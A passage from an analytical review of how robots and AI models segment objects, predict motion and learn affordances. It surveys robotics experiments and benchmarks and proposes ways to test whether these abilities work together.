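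PACO-PLUS, a European project that began in 2006, extended this approach to grasping. Its researchers built robots around object-action complexes, each of which links an object and an action to a prediction of how the action will change what the robot senses. Kraft, Krüger and colleagues (2010), in *Publication on fully grounded object-action complexes in terms of object shape*, describe how a robot acquires one. The robot starts with a reflex to grasp at promising edges and surfaces, without knowing which object they belong to. If it grips something, it turns it in front of the cameras and builds a three-dimensional model from whatever moves with the hand. The project called this stage the "birth of the object".

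The robot can now recognise the object's position and angle, so it practises picking the object up. It records the results as a grasp density, a probability distribution over the positions and orientations of the gripper relative to the object. A grasp density comes closer to an affordance than a mask labelled "graspable", because it describes what worked for one gripper. In a related experiment, a robot learned a general rule about how objects respond to pushes. It used the rule to push an object to the corner of a worktop, where the robot could grasp it.

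Engineers gave these robots some knowledge and abilities before they began learning. Kraft and colleagues' list includes knowledge of the robot's body, a vision system that extracts three-dimensional features and several ready-made behaviours.

### Learning masks by predicting motion

A neural network can learn to produce masks while it learns to predict the effects of a push. Song, in *Active Scene Understanding with Robot Interactions*, a talk from 2020, starts with SE3-Nets, which Byravan and Fox introduced in 2017. The network takes in a scene and a robot action and produces K masks, each with its own rotation and translation. It then predicts where every point will go:

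p′ = Σₖ Mₖ(p)(Rₖp + tₖ)

Mₖ(p) is the share of point p that belongs to mask k. Training compares the predicted positions with the actual ones, so nobody has to outline the objects by hand. If one mask covers both a mug and a spoon that moves differently, no single rotation and translation can fit both, and the error stays high until the network separates them.

An SE3-Net describes only what moves in the current step, so it loses objects that go out of sight. To address this, Song and others built DSR-Net, which keeps a three-dimensional model of the scene and updates it with each predicted motion. In one demonstration, DSR-Net still represented a cup hidden by another object, which V-JEPA 2 often failed to do with a hidden ball. DSR-Net's average error in predicting the motion of visible surfaces was 5.54, compared with 5.94 for a version without memory and 7.84 for SE3-Net.

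Slow pushes reveal an object's boundary but very little about its weight. Faster contact is more informative. A sliding object slows down at a rate of μg, the friction coefficient times gravitational acceleration. The mass cancels out, so the slide reveals friction alone. A collision with an object of known mass M can reveal the mass m:

m = Mv₂ / (v − v₁)

The moving object's speed is v before the collision and v₁ after it, and the object it hits moves off at v₂. If a mug sliding at 50 cm/s hits a stationary 200-gram block, slows to 20 cm/s and sends the block off at 60 cm/s, the mug weighs 200 × 60/(50 − 20) = 400 grams.

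Song's group trained a network, DensePhysNet, to predict how objects would move after slides and collisions, without giving it these formulas. The experimenters then showed it three blocks that looked identical to its depth camera, one with a metal ball inside and one with sandpaper underneath. The network's features distinguished the blocks once it had seen them move. In simulation, a simple readout could also estimate mass and friction from the features. These estimates improved with more interactions and with a mixture of slides and collisions.

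Engineers can also have a model guess physical properties from pictures. *PhysGraph* (Li, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) divides objects into parts and asks a language model what each part is made of and how it is hinged. It estimates mass by multiplying density by volume. The system can use the same information to keep a plastic plate out of an oven. Guessing from pictures is quicker than touching every object, but it would give the three blocks the same mass.

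A robot can also use predicted motion to choose its next push. A system in *Efficiently Manipulating Clutter via Learning and Search-Based Reasoning* (2025) segments a crowded table, then predicts how every object would shift and turn if the robot pushed one of them, including objects that others would bump into. It learned segmentation without human labels, using objects dropped at random. Information passes only from the masks to the predictor.

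### Learning what works by trying it

A robot can also learn affordances from its own successes and failures. In *Learning Affordance Landscapes for Interaction Exploration in 3D Environments*, Nagarajan and Grauman (2020) gave an agent in simulated kitchens seven actions, such as "take", "open" and "slice". The agent earned one point the first time each action succeeded on a particular object and nothing for repeating it, so it had to try new interactions to earn more.

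Every attempt also produces training labels for an affordance map, which estimates where in the current view each action would succeed. The program marks the spot where the agent acted and finds it again in every other frame from which it is visible. For each action, it then labels the pixels:

- y = 1 if the nearest attempt within 20 cm succeeded
- y = 0 if that attempt failed
- y = −1, meaning unknown, if the agent tried nothing within 20 cm

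The network learns two scores from these labels. One, a, estimates whether an action would succeed at a location. The other, n, estimates whether the location is one where the agent has no record of trying anything. The map shows:

Final score = a × (1 − n)

If a is 0.9 and n is 0.2 for a cupboard handle, the final score is 0.72. A patch of ceiling with an a of 0.6 and an n of 0.98 scores only 0.012. The agent uses the map and the camera image to decide where to go and what to try, and its new attempts improve the map.

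In kitchens it had not seen before, the agent matched the best alternative exploration method in 42% fewer steps and eventually discovered 1.33 times as many interactions. The learned map helped more than a map of visually prominent regions, so the benefit did not come only from giving the agent a second picture. On later tasks, such as washing objects at a sink, the learned exploration strategy and map raised success rates by up to 16%.

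This map represents affordances more directly than most hand-drawn masks, because its labels record what the agent managed to do. However, success depends on the simulator's rules, so the map does not reflect the size or strength of a real gripper. Failures can also be misleading, as when the agent tries to open a cupboard that is already open.

Segmentation might make the labels more precise. A 20-centimetre circle around a mug on a crowded table also covers the saucer, the spoon and some of the table, so these are labelled as places to "take" too. Nagarajan and Grauman tried a second version that marks the whole target object and nothing else, but this requires knowing where the object ends. *Learning Affordances from Interactive Exploration using an Object-level Map* (2025) criticises their agent for keeping no map of individual objects, which means it cannot tell that a cup seen from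 the door is the one it picked up earlier. According to the paper, this leaves the agent with few labels and a low success rate.

### From images straight to movements

Most of the robots above build an explicit record of objects or affordances, but vision-language-action models usually don't. These models take in camera images and an instruction such as "put the mug on the shelf", and produce movements. Physical Intelligence's π0, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and Nvidia's GR00T are examples.

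OpenVLA, an openly available example, turns an image into 256 vectors and passes them to a language model along with the instruction. Each direction of movement has a set of numbered intervals, and the model chooses an interval in much the same way as it would choose the next word. Such a model learns by imitating demonstrations. Training increases the average value of:

log π(a | o, s, l)

Here π is the probability the model gives to the demonstrated action a, o is the image, s is the robot's own sensor readings and l is the instruction. The value is −0.22 if the model gives this action a probability of 0.8, and −2.3 if the probability is 0.1. The formula has no term for masks, physical predictions or affordances. The network may learn something like them if they help it imitate the demonstrator, but training does not require it to.

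The strongest practical objection to the thesis is based on such models. A robot needs to get the mug onto the shelf, and how the scene is divided into objects matters only as far as it affects the movement. Engineers who choose the division in advance can get it wrong, by merging the mug with its saucer or leaving out a rim that the gripper needs. A network that receives the whole image can learn which details matter, and with enough demonstrations it should do better than a system limited by its designers' idea of an object. On this view, a large network will learn the abilities that Rutar and colleagues want to join, to the extent that its task requires them.

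TossingBot, another of the systems in Song's talk, gives this view some support. It learned to pick up objects from a bin and throw them into boxes without receiving object masks. For every point in the bin, its networks estimated whether a grasp would succeed and how fast to throw. At first, 5% of its grasps and none of its throws succeeded. After 14 hours of practice, 87% of its grasps and 85% of its throws did. Its features also came to group similar objects, such as ping-pong balls, although it had no labels for them.

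But TossingBot got its basic throwing speed from a physics formula, and its network learned from practice only a correction for how each object flies and where the gripper holds it. Similarly, OpenVLA and other vision-language-action models start with pretrained image encoders such as DINOv2, whose features already contain information about objects. Their success therefore doesn't show that a robot can do without that information.

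### Giving a policy slots instead of a grid

Experimenters can test whether representing a scene as separate objects helps a robot by changing only the form of the visual input. Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026) did this in *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, using a simulated arm that picks up a red cube and carries it to a target. They trained a policy, the network that chooses the arm's movements, on 1,000 demonstrations, then tested it with the cube and target in new positions. They froze the image encoders, so training the policy did not change them.

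| Visual input | Vectors from two cameras | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One global feature per camera | 2 | 32.6% |
| Coarse grid of patches | 32 | 31.7% |
| Slots | 14 | 55.0% |

The slots raised success by 22.4 percentage points over the global feature, although the coarse grid supplied more vectors than either. Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and the number of vectors does not. The first claim is well supported for this task, but the second is less certain. The coarse grid kept only 16 of the 196 patches from each camera, so it may have left out much of a small cube, while the slots drew on all 196. A policy that received every patch succeeded only 1% of the time, but because of limited memory it received a single frame and predicted only one step ahead, so the experimenters rightly do not treat it as a fair test of the full grid.

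Giving the policy the target's position helped about as much as giving it separate object slots. With slots but no target coordinates, the policy succeeded in 31.0% of attempts. Adding the target's position in the two images raised this to 55.0%, and better camera calibration and sharper images brought it to 68.7%.

The same design had a success rate of only 5.3% at stacking one cube on another. In 144 of 200 attempts, the robot never got hold of the cube. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the arm, which hides the cube from one camera as it approaches, and to the slots, which have no memory of earlier frames. They did not test a version with memory. If they are right, the policy could segment the cube but had no way to represent that it was still there when hidden, which is the kind of gap between abilities that the thesis predicts.

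### New lighting, textures and clutter

*Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of generalisation from moving a cube. It kept the tasks the same and changed how the scene looked. The real robot had to stack bowls in a pan, put a screwdriver in a drawer, drop cans in a bin and place plates in a rack, with 50 demonstrations of each task. The table gives success rates in per cent after the change.

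| Visual input | Real robot, extra objects | Real robot, new textures | Simulation, extra objects | Simulation, new textures | Simulation, new lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 grid | 6 | 8 | 39 | 27 | 52 |
| ResNet-50 grid | 15 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 22 |
| Slots built on DINOv2 | 27 | 29 | 21 | 48 | 71 |
| Slots also trained on robot video | 37 | 44 | 46 | 36 | 65 |

The first and third rows are the closest comparison, because both use DINOv2 and differ mainly in the added slot layer. Slots did better in four of the five tests. The best slot model averaged 41% on the real robot, against 7% for the DINOv2 grid, but some of that gap comes from the slot model's extra training on robot video.

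Slots did worse than the grid when the experimenters added clutter to the simulated scenes. With only ten slots, an extra object often shared a slot with the gripper or the object the robot needed. Providing 20 slots raised the robot-trained model's success in clutter to 60% but lowered it from 76% to about 61% in the original scenes, so the best number of slots depends on the scene. Chapin and colleagues suggest that the spare slots split objects into parts, which makes it harder for the policy to find the one it needs.

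They also tried masks from SAM, and the policy failed to learn the tasks. We can conclude little from this about whether masks are useful, because they gave the policy each object's appearance but not its position, which a robot needs to pick the object up.

### Adding relations to a language-model policy

*SlotVLA* (Hanyu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested slots in a vision-language-action model. It replaced OpenVLA's 256 image vectors with four slots, chosen for their relevance to the instruction. A second version added 16 to 24 vectors for relations, such as the one between the gripper and a bowl. The table below gives the average success rate, in per cent, for each set of ten simulated tasks, with 20 attempts per task.

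| Set of tasks | OpenVLA | Four slots | Slots and relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different goals, same layout | 77 | 77 | 86 |
| Different objects to handle | 70 | 90 | 91 |
| Different layouts | 72 | 48 | 60 |
| Long tasks with many objects | 56 | 12 | 31 |

Slots helped when a task involved a few objects in a familiar arrangement. The full grid worked better when the layout changed, and much better when the task had many steps. Scenes in these long tasks contain up to 29 objects, so a policy with four slots is unlikely to succeed if the filter discards something it will need later. Relation vectors recovered some of the lost performance, perhaps partly because they also draw on the full grid.

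OpenVLA, the less structured model, did better on the harder tasks, which is good evidence for the critics of explicit objects. The comparison should have favoured slots, because they learned from boxes and masks for every object and OpenVLA did not. Slots did cut the computation to about a third, even with the relation vectors.

Success depended heavily on keeping each slot attached to the same object over time. Without this consistency, the success rate on the first set fell from 77% to 38% for plain slots and from 86% to 40% for slots with relations. If the slot that holds the bowl changes from frame to frame, the policy has to find the bowl again each time, even when the masks for each image are good.

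### Planning with better and worse slots

Some robots use a world model to try out actions before taking them, instead of imitating a demonstrator. V-JEPA 2 can serve as such a model without representing objects separately. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) compares world models with and without slots on simulated tasks. In the main task, a round pusher has to slide a T-shaped block into a given position.

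To plan, a program proposes 300 sequences of actions and has the world model predict where each would lead. It keeps the best 30, proposes new sequences similar to them and repeats this for 30 rounds. With K slots, it scores each predicted result by its distance from the goal:

J = (1/K) Σₖ ‖zₖ − gₖ‖²

Here zₖ is the predicted contents of slot k, and gₖ is what the slot would contain if the goal were reached. The sum makes sense only if each object, such as the block, is in the same slot in both cases, so consistent slots matter for planning too.

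The team saved the slot encoder at different stages of its training and built a world model on each version, using the same planner. Versions with better masks led to more successful plans, with a correlation of 0.94 between mean best overlap and success. Once the masks reached a certain quality, improving them further made little difference. This comparison links segmentation to action more directly than one between two unrelated encoders. But a slot's contents probably improve during training along with its mask, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from better boundaries.

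Extra information and training could also make up for poor slots. A world model whose encoder mixed the block with its background succeeded in 74.7% of attempts, compared with 84.7% for one with clean slots. Its success rate rose to 85.3% when the team gave it information about the pusher's position and trained it to predict hidden slots.

The team then changed the scene's appearance. The slot model performed best with new object colours, but DINO-WM, which predicts a grid of DINOv2 features without slots, was nearly as robust. LeWM, which compresses the scene into one vector and learns its features from scratch, did much worse. Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude that pretrained features explain much of the robustness. The slot model used DINOv3, a newer encoder than DINO-WM's, so its small lead may not be due to slots.

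Every model failed when the shape of an object changed. Slots, which represent each object separately, made it easier to handle a change of colour, but none of the models captured the physics needed to predict how a new shape would move. An L-shaped block, for example, turns differently from a T-shaped one when pushed.

### Drawing masks and paths on the image

A more flexible approach keeps an existing policy and edits its input images. *PEEK* (Zhang, Memmel and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language model to predict which points in an image matter for an instruction and what path the gripper should take. A program blacks out everything except small squares around those points, then draws the path in red. The policy learns from images edited in the same way.

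To produce the training labels, a program tracked a grid of points through thousands of robot videos and kept the points that moved substantially, because these usually lay on the robot or on something it was handling. The principle is close to the one behind Qian and colleagues' robot, except that the pushes and grasps came from existing recordings made by others.

On a real robot, π0 was 2.5 times as successful with the edited pictures, and a much smaller policy was 3.4 times as successful, averaged over ordinary, cluttered and unfamiliar tasks. Masks from a ready-made object detector didn't improve either policy overall, because the detector often missed the right object and almost always missed the gripper. π0 had trained on a large collection of robot data, so its gain suggests that explicit guidance still helps after that much training. But some of the gain probably came from knowledge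 unrelated to object boundaries. For example, one instruction was to give a banana to Jensen Huang, and the path helps a policy that can't recognise him more than the mask does.

A simulated cube-stacking test measured the effect of each kind of guidance. Without either, a policy succeeded in 33.5% of attempts. Paths alone raised this to 52.8%, masks alone to 65.6% and both together to 73.6%. The masks helped mainly by removing an extra cube that the policy might otherwise have picked up.

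Zhang and colleagues also tested whether one network should learn to predict both paths and masks. Learning both raised the average IoU of the masks from 0.58 to 0.69 and left the accuracy of the paths about the same. So learning where the gripper will go can help a network find the parts of the scene that matter, although these masks are groups of squares and don't follow the edges of objects.

The slot experiments could not have shown such an effect, because they tested only the form of the input. In all four, the slots were fixed before the policy or world model began to learn, so a bad slot could not be corrected after a failed grasp. The robots that learn by pushing do use the results of their actions to get better at finding the mug, but none has to put it on a shelf.

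## Testing whether the abilities work together

Most tests of object understanding score one ability at a time, such as outlining a mug or noticing that one has vanished. Rutar and colleagues reviewed work of this kind and concluded that AI systems lack functional integration. They sorted the work into four groups by how much a system knows about the world in advance and how much it interacts with its surroundings.

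| World knowledge | Interaction | Example | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | MONet | Divide computer-drawn scenes into objects without using labels |
| High | None | Flamingo | Answer questions about pictures and videos |
| Low | High | PHYRE | Solve simulated physics puzzles, such as making two objects touch, in few attempts |
| High | High | LLM-AAI | Steer an agent around a simulated arena, using a general-purpose language model |

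Systems in the first three groups tend to have one strong ability, and researchers often supply what the other abilities would have produced. The Neural Physics Engine, for instance, is given a scene already divided into objects and predicts each object's velocity from its neighbours. Rutar and colleagues see the fourth group as the way forward, though they say it is still small.

The sorting is rougher than it looks in the table. Rutar and colleagues describe Flamingo as relying on pre-segmented inputs, although it takes in ordinary images and video. They put the Segment Anything models in the same group, even though those models do the segmenting themselves. They also count Physion as interactive, though its models only observe. In section 3.5, they attribute a high degree of integration to the first three groups, but this is evidently a slip, because both the discussion that follows and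 the paper's conclusion attribute it to the fourth group.

### What separate scores leave open

Rutar and colleagues claim in their abstract that existing benchmarks cannot detect a lack of integration, and in their conclusion that AI systems lack integration. The first claim is well supported, since a score for masks doesn't measure whether a system would use those masks to predict anything. But it doesn't support the second. Someone who has passed separate tests in swimming, cycling and running may or may not be able to finish a triathlon.

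Sometimes a system's design is enough to show that it lacks an ability. The Neural Physics Engine must be given its objects in advance, so we know without an experiment that it can't segment. We can't tell from the design of a large network trained on many kinds of data which abilities it has.

In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) used separate scores to look for links between abilities. They tested 230 models on their benchmark, CoreCognition, which has 1,503 questions about images and videos and covers 12 abilities that children develop at different ages. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of the abilities.

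| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling where one object ends and another begins | 86 | 87 | 79 | 83 |
| Object permanence | 88 | 53 | 57 | 32 |
| Intuitive physics | 92 | 59 | 75 | 52 |
| Tool use | 92 | 97 | 98 | 95 |

These models from 2024 and early 2025 beat people at choosing tools but did far worse at keeping track of hidden objects. Across all the models, scores on object permanence and some other early abilities correlated only weakly with scores on most later ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the later abilities don't depend on the earlier ones as they do in people.

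That goes further than the correlations allow. They show whether models that are good at one thing tend to be good at another, but not whether any single model uses its grasp of permanence when it chooses a tool. Li and colleagues also wrote each question to avoid overlap with the other abilities. Models could therefore have thoroughly connected abilities and still show weak correlations, because no question requires the connection.

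### Steering an agent around an arena

A task that requires several abilities at once seems a better test. Animal-AI is a simulated three-dimensional arena in which agents face problems modelled on animal experiments. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a virtual laboratory for studying animal and artificial intelligence together. The agent is a ball that must reach green or yellow spheres and avoid red ones. A 2019 competition attracted more than 60 entrants. Its 900 tasks, now publicly available, form ten levels, from fetching a visible reward (level 1) to remembering a hidden one (level 8) and using objects as tools (level 10).

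Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, used this arena to test three language models that accept images: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their framework, LLM-AAI, gives the model a picture from the agent's viewpoint. The model replies with a short script made up of three commands:

- Go, with a distance, moves the agent forwards or backwards.
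- Turn, with an angle, rotates it.
- Think lets the model write down what is in view and what it plans to do.

The program runs the script, takes a new picture and sends it to the model along with everything that came before. Each model attempted 40 tasks, four from each level, and tried each task three times. Fifty-nine children aged 6 to 10 had already played the same tasks.

The models completed some of the tasks in the first two levels and very few after that. The children outperformed the models at every level, and no model did better than the ten best competition agents at any level. Those agents had an advantage because they had trained in the arena, but the children had only watched a two-minute video. When the experimenters added a worked example to the instructions and repeated the first three levels, the scores hardly changed overall.

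Rutar and colleagues treat LLM-AAI as an example of integration. They reason that an agent in the arena must segment what it sees, predict how things will behave and recognise what it can do with them, with each process informing the others. This describes what a good solution to the harder tasks would involve, but it doesn't show that the models did any of it, and they mostly failed those tasks. The tasks they passed require much less. For example, an agent can fetch a green ball from an open floor by turning until something green is in the middle of the picture and then moving forwards.

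The failures are no easier to interpret, because a model that understood the scene perfectly could still have failed. The model received a picture only after each script had finished, so an agent that turned through 180 degrees could sweep past a reward at 90 degrees without the model ever seeing it. Momentum also carried the agent further than the command specified. Models often lined the agent up almost correctly, just missed the reward and had to come back for it. To limit costs, Mecattaf and colleagues stopped each attempt after 30 scripts, while the children and the competition agents could act at every moment until time ran out.

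Animal researchers have made this kind of mistake. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes early experiments in which a person hid a reward in a container, moved the container out of the dog's sight and left the reward in a new place. The dogs searched badly, so researchers concluded that dogs lacked object permanence. Later work showed that the dogs were following the container instead of the reward, and other tests suggest that dogs have object permanence.

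Mecattaf and colleagues recommend following up with tests that target one ability more precisely. GIBSONA, the General Interaction Battery: Simple Object Navigation and Affordances, does this for affordances. Rutar, Markelius and others built it inside Animal-AI, with many superficially different versions of each task so that an agent can't succeed by memorising how one version looks. An agent also has to see and steer to pass, so it could fail because it does either of these badly, even if it understands affordances.

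The Embodied Agent Interface is the other example in the fourth group. It tests how well language models plan household tasks in two simulators, and Rutar and colleagues report results for 18 models. The benchmark scores four steps separately: interpreting the goal, breaking it into smaller goals, ordering the actions and predicting what each action requires and changes. This makes failures much easier to locate than in LLM-AAI. One common error was to leave out a precondition. For example, a plan might have a robot put a mug into a cupboard without first opening the door. But the models receive a written description of the objects, their states and the available actions, so this benchmark supplies the segmentation too.

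### Results from 2026

The three models tested in LLM-AAI date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. More recent models have been given different tests. GPT-6 Astra completed most of its trials with the two-armed robot even without masks, so a general-purpose model can now complete some handling tasks.

Its results on planning are weaker. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduced Causal Plan, which includes a benchmark of 1,200 questions about videos and images, mostly of people handling things. The questions cover whether an action is possible, what it will change, how steps fit together and how to recover when something goes wrong. The table gives the average score out of 100.

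| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 86.97 |
| Causal Planner, a small model trained for this | 45.28 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.18 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that Causal Planner started from | 33.23 |

Lu and colleagues take Causal Planner's first place as evidence that specialised training teaches physical reasoning better than model size does. Some of its lead probably comes from training on examples that resemble the test, since GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, wrote both the training examples and the benchmark questions, though from different videos. On three benchmarks from other groups, Causal Planner averaged 57.35, behind GPT-6 Astra's 60.75. It still scored about three to five points higher than its starting model on each of the three, so some of what it learned carries over to other tests.

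This benchmark comes closer to testing the abilities together. One set of questions asks about spatial conditions for an action, such as whether there is enough room. Another asks about affordances, such as whether an object can be opened. A third requires the model to combine both kinds of condition and explain why the action is possible at that moment. Lu and colleagues selected the 100 questions for each set separately, so the scores don't show whether a model that gets both parts right also gets the combination right. Experimenters could check this if all three sets used the same clips. The benchmark also tests reasoning about recorded events, without involving a robot.

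*TriPhysBench* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to test combined abilities directly. A typical problem is to estimate the kinetic energy of a moving hand. The model has to measure the speed of the wrist in a video, look up the usual mass of a hand and put both into ½mv². At 3 metres per second and 0.4 kilograms, the answer is 1.8 joules. The best of six models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, answered 50.38% of the 410 questions correctly.

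The low score alone can't show that the abilities fail to combine, because a model that often misjudges speed will get many answers wrong however well it reasons. In the part of Sun and colleagues' benchmark that depends on measurement, the easy questions state every observation, the medium ones leave out one and the hard ones leave out two. If the questions were otherwise the same, the drop in score from easy to medium would show how much accuracy a model loses when it has to measure something for itself. But the three levels contain 82, 77 and 69 questions, so the questions can't all be matched across levels.

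Developers still mostly report separate scores. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), Tencent researchers evaluate a model for robots on 38 benchmarks in three levels, from understanding the current scene to planning over many steps. The model came first among models of similar size on 19 of the benchmarks. The researchers also tested it on navigation, which requires a model to keep using what it sees. Neither kind of result shows whether a model that recognises an affordance in one benchmark would act on it in another. *DeepPHY* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that it would, at least for 2025 models, because it found that models able to describe physical events often couldn't use that knowledge to predict and control what happened.

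### Comparing the parts with the whole

A better test would measure each ability separately and then all of them together, in the same scenes. Suppose a robot has to lift a white mug off a white saucer in 100 different scenes. It has to distinguish the mug from the saucer, predict what will move when it lifts the mug, and choose a workable grasp. Suppose also that a mistake in any of these steps ruins the attempt.

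The experimenters first test each step separately, with correct inputs. To test the grasp, for example, they give the robot a perfect mask and a correct prediction. The robot passes each step in 90 of the 100 scenes. Then they stop supplying these inputs and have it do the whole task.

If the abilities carry over, the robot should succeed in the scenes where it passed every step. The number of these scenes depends on how often different steps fail in the same scene. Each step fails in 10 scenes, which makes 30 failures in all.

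| Where the failures fall | Scenes with at least one failure | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| All three steps fail in the same 10 scenes | 10 | 90% |
| The failures are independent of one another | About 27 | About 73% |
| No two steps fail in the same scene | 30 | 70% |

Success on the whole task should therefore lie between 70% and 90%. For pass rates p₁, p₂ and p₃ and whole-task success W, the general rule is:

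p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2 ≤ W ≤ the smallest of p₁, p₂ and p₃

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero. A score of 55% would be too low for the failures of the separate steps to explain, so something must go wrong when the robot works from its own outputs instead of correct ones.

A score inside the range is less informative than it looks. Because the scenes are the same throughout, the experimenters know exactly where the robot passed all three steps and don't have to rely on the limits. Suppose there are 78 such scenes, with these results:

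| | Whole task succeeds | Whole task fails |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all three steps | 66 | 12 |
| Failed at least one step | 5 | 17 |

The total is 71%, which is within the limits. But in 12 scenes the robot failed the whole task even though it could do every part of it. Those are the scenes to check for a lack of integration.

The cause may be an ordinary segmentation error. A mask that passes its own test can still leave out the handle, so the grasp planner receives a worse input than the perfect mask it had before. To find which ability causes the loss, experimenters can replace the correct inputs with the robot's own outputs one at a time, as the levels of TriPhysBench do more loosely. If the robot chooses a good grasp in 90 scenes with a perfect mask and a correct prediction, in 72 with its own mask and the correct prediction, and in 70 with its own mask and prediction, most of the loss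 comes from the mask.

The five successes in the bottom row also need explaining, since the robot completed the whole task even though it couldn't do one of its parts. It may have used a shortcut, such as pinching the highest white edge in view, which works without separating the mug from the saucer. Or it may have corrected a bad mask after seeing the saucer stay behind, which a one-way chain can't do because it has no feedback. Enough successes like these could push the total above 90%, so the upper limit applies only if the robot can't recover from an early mistake.

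Shortcuts can also inflate the scores for single steps. Li and colleagues checked for this with 45 pairs of questions in which the wording stays the same but a change to the picture reverses the correct answer. One original shows a bridge that seems to get narrower only because it recedes into the distance. A model that has learned the stock answer to such pictures gets the original right and the altered version wrong. Many models did this, including GPT-4o, and others failed the originals. Experimenters could make a similar change to the mug test by putting a taller white sugar bowl next to the mug, so that the highest white edge belongs to the bowl.

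Clumsiness, by contrast, lowers the score. If the robot's fingers slip in 20 of the 100 scenes even when it receives a perfect plan, carrying out the plan is a fourth step with a pass rate of 80%. The limits then become 50% and 80%, so a score of 60% no longer shows that anything is wrong with the connections. Unless the experimenters measure this step separately, they would mistake slips for failures of understanding. LLM-AAI needed a similar check, such as telling the model exactly where the reward was and seeing whether it could steer the agent there.

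Chance can also affect the results. Mecattaf and colleagues used the setting that should make a language model's answers most repeatable, and the answers still varied. A robot might similarly pass a step once in a scene and fail it the next time, which would look like a failure to combine abilities. The experimenters would therefore have to repeat every test several times in every scene, which is expensive with a real robot.

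### Changing one ability and watching the others

A one-way chain can do well on all of these comparisons because they test only whether outputs reach the later steps, not whether later steps affect earlier ones. To find out which abilities use which, experimenters have to interfere with one and see whether the others change.

Lu and colleagues did a crude version of this when they removed the pictures and videos from their questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 36.99 to 20.07, and models without pictures did about as well as random guessing on the multiple-choice tasks. So the models do rely on visual input, but removing all of it at once can't show whether they were using boundaries, motion or something else.

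A more precise experiment would corrupt a single output, for example by extending the mug's mask to include the saucer. A system that uses the mask to predict motion should predict that the saucer will rise with the mug, and it might choose a different grasp. If neither the prediction nor the grasp changes, the later steps aren't using the mask. As a control, the experimenters should also make an equally large error in the mask of a spoon at the far end of the table. If that changes the grasp on the mug just as much, the system is probably reacting to strange input, and the result isn't evidence of how it uses boundaries.

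The same experiment works in reverse. The robot lifts only the mug, but the experimenters feed the system a false report that the saucer came up too. If the system is integrated, it should at least become less certain of the boundary between the mug and the saucer.

This is harder when one network does everything and has no separate mask to corrupt. With a language model in Animal-AI, experimenters could edit the model's notes. If it writes that the reward is behind the left-hand wall, they can change "left" to "right" before it chooses its next move. If the model goes left anyway, the note probably wasn't guiding it. If it goes right, the note affects its choice, though the model may simply be giving the text more weight than the picture.

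Experimenters can change the agent's body without access to its network. In Animal-AI, the agent is a ball one unit wide, so it fits through a gap of one and a half units. If experimenters make it two units wide and let it roll around an open floor to adjust to its new size, it should start taking the long way round. The test should count only the route it chooses before it first touches the sides of the gap, since any agent will turn back once it is stuck. Changing the ball's colour should not affect its route. The extra width should not change the agent's estimate of where the walls are or its prediction of whether a reward remains behind them.
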